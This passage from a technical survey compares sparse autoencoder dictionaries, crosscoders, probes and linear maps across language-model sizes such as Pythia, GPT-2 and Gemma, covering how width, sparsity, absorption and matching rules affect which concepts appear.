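T↑(h_A) = P↑h_A + b↑ and T↓(h_B) = P↓h_B + b↓.

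They trained the maps to turn each model's activations into the other's on the same text, with an extra penalty when mapping activations to the other model and back failed to return the original. For a fixed layer of the small model, they chose the layer of the large model whose activations were most similar by SVCCA.

To test a map, they ran a text through the lower layers of one model, used the map to convert the activations, and passed the result through the upper layers of the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

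| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predict text, so a linear map preserves much of what the upper layers need. But none does better than the small model alone, and the one that starts in Gemma 2 2B and finishes in Gemma 2 9B has a loss 39% higher than the 9B alone.

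A whole dictionary can be transferred in the same way. Chen and colleagues mapped the large model's activations down, applied the small model's SAE and mapped the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear apart from the added constants, the result is an SAE for the large model, with encoder EP↓ and decoder P↑D. In Gemma, the share of unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42, so the small model's dictionary does not fully describe the large model. It is still a useful starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, training from the transferred dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

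Probes transferred better. On eight yes/no classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's residual stream and applied to Pythia-160M's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M. Probes on a few transferred latents were nearly as accurate as probes on the larger model's own latents after retraining, and usually more accurate than probes on random latents even without retraining. This suggests that a safety team might be able to reuse a probe on a new model size without new labels. However, the maps were trained only on general web text, and Chen and colleagues leave chat-formatted text to future work, so it is unclear whether probes for refusal or capitulation would transfer equally well.

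Steering gave more mixed results. Directions that make a model answer in another language transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others. Transfer was better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

The researchers also used the two GPT-2 models to study which latents transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a latent structural if it fired on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. To measure transfer, they compared each latent's estimated contribution to next-token predictions before and after the move.

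Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while most semantic latents transferred either well or badly, with few in between. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width to represent more specific meanings. That would fit the finding that small models' neurons cover broad categories that larger models split. But a semantic latent could also transfer badly because the map's training data had too few examples of its topic.

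### What a small model's dictionary leaves out

A dictionary learned only from a small model can't identify what a larger model has that the small one lacks. At most, the dictionary's reconstruction error shows that something is missing.

Part of that error comes from the difference in width between the models, as Chen and colleagues point out. A dictionary transferred from Gemma 2 2B can describe at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B, which leaves at least 1,280 it cannot describe. The transferred dictionary's error also means little unless it is compared with the error of a dictionary trained on the 9B model, which leaves some variance unexplained too.

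Adding the large model to a frozen SharedSAE removes the width limit, because the new decoder can point in any direction. But the new encoder could activate a rarely used latent for a concept that the small models lack. The error would then stay low even though the latent's old description would be wrong for the large model. In the four-model dictionary, more than half of the latents were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens in every model, so many latents could be reused this way. Researchers would have to check that each latent still activates on the same text, as Ognev and colleagues did for their added models.

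To find out what is missing, researchers could subtract the reconstruction from the large model's activations and study the remainder. A probe trained on labelled examples would show whether the remainder contains information about a known concept, such as being tested, and a second sparse dictionary could look for unlabelled concepts. As with unmatched latents, researchers would still need to probe the small model's own activations for any candidate concept.

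### Joint dictionaries across sizes of one family

The closest thing to a shared dictionary for a size ladder comes from Yu and colleagues' study of distillation. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores each token. For each experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. A model "dominates" a latent if, after correcting for width, it has more than half of the latent's total decoder length.

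| Student | Teacher | Latents dominated by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning | 19 |

At most about 0.1% of the latents lean strongly towards the larger model. The examples Yu and colleagues describe include titles of works, religious texts, place names and symbols in formulas, and none concerns safety. These latents are still present in the student, but for the two 7B teachers, their directions are on average about a third as long in the student as in the teacher.

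The design probably undercounts what is specific to the larger model. The student fills two of the crosscoder's three places, so a teacher's direction must be longer than the student's two combined to dominate. Errors on the student also count twice in training, which favours latents that reconstruct the student well. The crosscoder explained about 81% of the variance in the 1.5B student but only 76% to 77% in the 7B teachers, and some of the larger model's own concepts could be in the variance it missed. The same-size teacher had no latents of its own, but it is a weak control because its developers made it by training the student further.

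The study offers a hint about distilled models on a size ladder. Distillation did not pass the teachers' own latents on to the student. The student's share of those latents' length was the same before and after, and the firing rates of over 98% of frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. But this was a short round of training on mathematics questions, so the results may be a poor guide to models such as Gemma 3 that learned from a teacher throughout pretraining.

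*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, using three random seeds, so it tracks concepts across training time instead of model size. No one seems to have trained a joint dictionary on three or more sizes from one family. Doing so may be feasible at small sizes, since the four-model SharedSAE took about four hours to train on a single GPU. The Pythia models also share a tokenizer, so they wouldn't need the alignment step.

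## How dictionary quality changes with model size

Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, so researchers can compare model sizes without training their own. The training settings are almost the same at every size, but the dictionaries' quality may still differ. A dictionary large enough for a 270M model may be too small for a 27B model, and may therefore lack a concept that the larger model represents.

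### One recipe for ten models

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of the five sizes. The set also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and crosscoders that span four layers of one model.

Every layer has dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents, with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, have a wider choice of residual-stream dictionaries, with four widths up to about a million latents and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150.

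The SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, so training steers it towards a target L* by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)².

A trained dictionary's L0 can differ somewhat from its target. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* groups dictionaries by L0 as "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) or "large" (60 to 150). Two "large" dictionaries can differ more than twofold in L0, so researchers should check the exact value for each one.

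Parts of the training recipe are well suited to comparing model sizes. The four selected layers lie at the same relative depths in every model. For one combination of width and L0, the release includes dictionaries trained from other random seeds, so researchers can measure how much dictionaries differ within the same model, which they couldn't do with the Gemma 2 set. But the dictionaries for instruction-tuned models were trained partly on each model's own replies to users, so their training text differs between sizes.

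The largest mismatch comes from width. The table shows the expansion factor for each of the two standard widths, and what share of the hidden size an L0 of 100 represents.

| Model | Hidden size | Expansion factor, 16,384 latents | Expansion factor, 262,144 latents | L0 of 100 as a share of hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 25.6 | 410 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 14.2 | 228 | 8.7% |
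| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 102 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 68 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 49 | 1.9% |

With 16,384 latents, the smallest model has more than 25 latents per residual stream dimension, and the largest has three. Only the 270M and 4B models can be matched exactly on this ratio, because the 4B's residual stream is four times as wide and the available dictionary widths also increase by factors of four. At the four selected depths, 16,384 latents on the 270M and 65,536 on the 4B both give 25.6 latents per dimension.

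McDougall and colleagues measure quality by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. They also replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure the rise in next-token loss. On the 1B model, wider and less sparse dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents about as easily. The plot of this trade-off covers only the 1B model, so it doesn't show whether 16,384 latents work as well on the 27B.

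### How error depends on width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues measured this dependence on GPT-4 with TopK dictionaries trained to convergence. For n latents, of which k are active, the error relative to always guessing the average was

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is the error that would remain in an extremely wide dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from unstructured noise in the activations. The formula gives these errors:

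| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 | 
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 262,144 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limit for very wide dictionaries | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Starting from 16,384 latents and k = 32, widening the dictionary 16 times lowers the error about as much as activating nearly eight times as many latents. The formula holds only while k is far below the hidden size, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches it. An L0 of 100 is much closer to the hidden size of Gemma 3 270M than to that of Gemma 3 27B.

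Larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary width reduced their error less. A large model may therefore have more error than a small one even if its dictionary is proportionally wider.

A dictionary with lower error doesn't always have better latents. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that denser dictionaries matched known concepts better up to a point, while sparser ones had latents that simple word patterns could describe. On Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that five types of dictionary, all with an L0 of about 32, left between 4% and 16% of the variance unexplained. In the type with the lowest error, only 72% of the latents were usable, partly because hundreds were duplicates.

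Dictionary width can matter more than model size for some practical uses. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a document search test with ready-made Gemma 2 dictionaries, the 2B and 9B models did about equally well with 16,000 latents, and that widening the dictionary helped more than using the larger model.

### How a concept can appear, divide or vanish

Changing the dictionary can change which concepts seem to exist, even if the model stays the same.

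A concept can appear because the dictionary became wide enough to include it. In the simplest model of SAE training, each concept takes one latent and the dictionary learns the most common concepts first. The 20,000th most common concept would then be missing from a dictionary with 16,384 latents but present in one with 65,536.

The same mechanism can make a concept disappear from the dictionary as the model grows. Suppose "the user is testing me" is the 15,000th most common concept in a small model. If a larger model also represents 10,000 more common concepts, this one drops to 25,000th place. With 16,384 latents for each model, only the small model's dictionary would contain the concept.

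Feature splitting can make a concept harder to detect with a single latent. In a wider dictionary, one latent for "the user objects" might split into four, for objections based on doubt, authority, emotion and social pressure. If the four kinds are equally common and no latent fires by mistake, the best single latent detects a quarter of objections. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which would fail a threshold of 0.70.

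Absorption stops a general latent from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a model adds a direction g to its activations for every harmful request, and also a direction w if the request concerns weapons. A dictionary could learn one latent for g and another for w, and activate both on weapons requests. Alternatively, the second latent could have direction g + w and activate on weapons requests while the general latent stays off. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent for weapons requests instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

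If 30% of harmful requests concern weapons and a separate weapons latent fires on them instead of the general latent, the general latent misses that 30% and its AUROC is 0.85. In a narrower dictionary with no room for a weapons latent, the general latent would have an AUROC of 1. A researcher who reads only the general latent would therefore get a worse result from the wider dictionary.

The amount of training also affects absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the absorption score for dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B rose from about 0.10 to 0.21 as the amount of random training data grew a hundredfold. These dictionaries had well over a thousand active latents per token, so absorption isn't limited to very sparse ones.

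Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which should reduce absorption. This method trains several nested dictionaries at once, so the first latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest. A general latent that doesn't fire on weapons would do badly at that. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether the method also resolves splitting.

A concept's latents can also switch off when the text becomes more detailed. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) applied Gemma 3 dictionaries to phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay active when the adjective is added, but many switched off. With TopK, some loss is unavoidable because only k latents can be active at once, so each new one must replace another. If k stays fixed, a larger model that represents more about each token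 could displace a concept's latent in the same way.

### Features that use up many latents

These examples assume that each concept is either present or absent. Some features are continuous, such as the day of the year, which a model might represent as a position on a circle. Researchers call this a feature manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how such features change what a wider dictionary learns.

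Small SAEs trained on points from a circle divided it into shorter and shorter arcs as the number of latents grew. Each arc had its own latent, and the loss kept falling slightly. A dictionary might therefore use new latents to divide a common feature more finely instead of to represent rarer features.

To see when this happens, they assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents leaves an error of n^−β. A small β means that the error falls slowly, so a feature can usefully absorb many latents. The number of features D that a dictionary of N latents finds is then

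- proportional to N if β is larger than α
- proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller than α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 16 times wider finds only about nine times as many features. The shortfall can be much larger. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping and the SAEs didn't divide the shape as finely. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may be minor. Still, the number of latents is a poor measure of how many concepts a model has, since a larger model could use more latents simply because its continuous features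 have more complicated shapes.

### Rules for matching dictionaries

Researchers can try to make dictionaries comparable in at least five ways, each of which leaves something unequal.

| What they hold equal | What can still pass for an effect of model size |
|---|---|
| Width | The larger model may have more concepts competing for the same latents |
| Expansion factor | The larger model's wider dictionary has more splitting and needs more training |
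| L0 | The same number of active latents may describe less of a larger model's activations |
| Explained variance | A few very large components can dominate the score |
| Effect on next-token loss | Concepts that rarely affect the next token hardly count |

Explained variance is particularly hard to compare. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 4 and 64 active latents on the middle layer of ten models. In most of the models, the first principal component accounted for over 90% of the variance. This component comes from a few extremely large activations that help direct the model's attention and are often nearly the same regardless of the text.

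SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. If w is its share of the variance, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w).

In Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The dominant direction's share of total variance, w, was 0.934 in Pythia-160M, 0.964 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.957 in Pythia-6.9B. If a dictionary for each Pythia model left 1% of total variance unexplained, all of it outside the dominant direction, the three dictionaries would leave about 15%, 28% and 23% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring error outside the dominant direction, or by removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards.

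The scale used to report loss can also mislead. Many studies report the share of loss recovered, where 0% means the dictionary does no better than setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even poor dictionaries score well. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure. Yet Gao and colleagues found that when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

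Which model has the better dictionary can also depend on the rule used to compare them. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with an expansion factor of 8 on four instruction-tuned models. The KL divergence in the table measures how much each model's predictions changed when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced its activations.

| Model | Latents | Active latents | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Features counted as interpretable |
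|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 0.17 | 851 | 433 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 0.21 | 424 | 13,229 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 0.24 | 495 | 5,319 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 0.30 | 200 | 14,022 |

In both families, the larger model's dictionary has higher reconstruction error but lower KL divergence than the smaller model's. A researcher would therefore improve the larger model's dictionary to equalize reconstruction error, but the smaller model's to equalize KL divergence. These two choices could lead to opposite conclusions about which model has more concepts.

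### Do larger models have more interpretable features?

The count in the last column of the table rises 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, which has only 16 times as many parameters. This looks like strong evidence that larger models contain more structure for a dictionary to find, as Zeng and colleagues conclude.

Much of the rise in interpretable latents could come from the tool. From the 1B to the 8B Llama, their number grows 2.6-fold, but the dictionary's width and the number of active latents both double. The share of latents counted as interpretable rises only from 32% to 43%. The 1B model was also derived from the 8B, so the two are not independent.

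The increase in Qwen is much larger, about 30-fold with a dictionary four times as wide, but the counting rule may inflate the count for wide models. A latent counts if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts. This threshold was presumably the same for every model, because Zeng and colleagues list only the range of layers and the number of active latents as settings they adapted to each one.

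They also rescaled each activation vector so that its squared length equals the hidden size. If the latents' directions have length 1, an activation at the threshold of 15 contributes 225 to the squared length. That is 25% of the total in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the hidden size is 896, but only 6% in the 7B, where it is 3,584. At most three perpendicular latents could therefore pass the threshold on each token in the small model, compared with 15 in the large one. A threshold that grew with the square root of the hidden size would be fairer.

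The number of features found also depends on the method, even when the model stays the same. ScopeSAE picks the layer that most affects the prediction at each token, rather than using one fixed layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, it found 5,319 features, nearly twice the 2,916 found by an ordinary TopK dictionary of the same width on one layer. Tripling the training data added only 5%. Counts from different papers therefore shouldn't be combined to measure the effect of model size.

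### Do features last longer in larger models?

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, report a trend on a cleaner ladder. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately. Theirs lets each latent carry some of its activation over to the next token:

state(t) = λ × state(t − 1) + (1 − λ) × activation(t).

The decoder rebuilds the residual stream from these states. Each latent has its own learned λ between 0 and 0.999, so a latent that tracks a document's topic can have a high λ, while one that detects a particular word can have a low λ.

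Luo and colleagues trained one such SAE on each of seven Pythia models, always with 16,384 latents and about 20 new activations per token. The median λ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The rise was fairly consistent across the seven models, with a rank correlation of 0.893 between model size and median λ. They suggest that larger models may devote more features to long contexts.

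The timescales are short. With λ = 0.338, a latent keeps 34% of its state after one token and 11% after two. Even at the 95th percentile in the 12B model, where λ is 0.622, a latent loses half its state in about 1.5 tokens. We can therefore learn little from the median about features that persist over a whole conversation.

Using the same settings for every model could also produce the trend. With 16,384 latents, the expansion factor falls from 21 at 160M to 3.2 at 12B. The sparsity limit applies only to new activations, so the decoder can also use carried-over states. In Pythia-160M, about 22 latents per token had new activations, but 476 had a state above zero. If 20 new activations describe a larger model's residual stream less completely, keeping old ones helps more during training, and λ rises even if the model's own features don't last any longer.

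Results from two models fit this explanation. Limiting the decoder to the 20 largest states lowered explained variance by 1.2 percentage points in Pythia-160M and by 3.6 points in Gemma 2 2B, which is harder to reconstruct. The models come from different families, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Luo and colleagues varied the starting values of λ and the length of the training texts on Pythia-160M. The median λ stayed between 0.122 and 0.151, so neither choice explains the gap between model sizes. They did not vary the dictionary's width and number of active latents on one model. If λ rises when the dictionary gets narrower, at least part of the trend comes from the dictionary.

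### Do labels mean the same at every size?

Matching latents by description assumes that their labels accurately describe what they do. Karne (2026) checked this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because the same words can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet.

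Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described a topic. A latent with a correct topic label should also fire on the Serbian version. The table shows how often the selected latents in Gemma 3 27B did not.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
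| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not on the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic. The selection included only latents that had already fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentences, so it exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other two languages. It doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts.

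Karne reports the same ordering in the 1B and 12B models, where the gap between the scripts again grows with depth. The expansion factor falls from 14 to 3 over this range, so the ordering probably doesn't depend on a particular expansion factor. But the size of the gaps could depend on the dictionary. With so few active latents, a more specific latent may have fired in place of the labelled one, as in absorption. Karne notes that a related latent may fire instead, but did not check which ones did.

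Two latents with the same label may cover different ranges of text, which can mislead a comparison of model sizes. If a "deception" latent fires on Serbian text in a 27B model but not in a 1B model, the cause could be a difference in the models' knowledge of Serbian, the widths of their dictionaries, or the examples the labeller happened to read.

### Feature histories in two Pythia models

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched the expansion factor instead of the width. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 64 on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers and seven points in training. They paired latents between successive checkpoints by correlating their activations, and looked for "carriers", latents that stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after training began.

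| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Carriers present after the first 1% of training | 73% | 59% |
| Active latents linked to a carrier | 64% | 53% |
| Rise in loss when all carriers are removed | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Rise in loss when similar but less stable latents are removed | 0.57 | 0.14 |

A latent counts as linked if a chain of overlapping firing patterns connects it to a carrier. In both models, the carriers matter more to the model's predictions than other latents of similar breadth, and most of them form early. Stecher and colleagues treat the carriers as a scaffold around which later features develop.

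The near-identical carrier counts don't show that the scaffold stays the same size as models grow. The last layer of the 160M model produced no carriers, which the paper attributes to that layer's representations failing to provide a stable basis. Among layers that did produce carriers, the 160M model therefore averages 17 per layer and the 410M model about 12. A carrier must also survive matching between separately trained dictionaries. The 410M model's dictionaries are wider, and wider dictionaries tend to agree less, so fewer of its latents may pass.

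The lower coverage in the 410M model has the same problem, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The evidence that carriers form early and matter for prediction is stronger because it comes from comparisons within each model.

The method also misses most concepts that matter for safety, because it counts a latent as active only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens. A latent for deception or evaluation would rarely fire that often. The carriers mostly track common properties of text, such as word structure and discourse markers.

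### Following one safety concept through Gemma 3

No published study seems to have followed a safety-relevant latent across the Gemma 3 sizes. The earlier dictionary analysis of evaluation awareness covered only the tuned 1B model.

The released dictionaries would support such a study. The four selected depths, four widths and three L0 targets give 48 residual-stream dictionaries per model, or 240 for the five base models. Researchers could run the same labelled texts through all of them, use one set of texts to choose the latent in each dictionary that best detects the concept, and score that latent on another set.

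Researchers should score small groups of latents as well as single ones, because a concept that has split across four latents can look absent when each is tested alone. A linear probe on the original activations would show whether the dictionaries have missed a concept that the model represents.

The full grid also helps show whether a concept seems to appear at 4B because of the dictionary or because of the model. The dictionary is the more likely cause if the concept appears at only one width. If it appears at all 12 combinations of width and L0, and the probe shows the same change, a difference between the models is more likely, though the 4B model differs from the 1B in training data as well as size.
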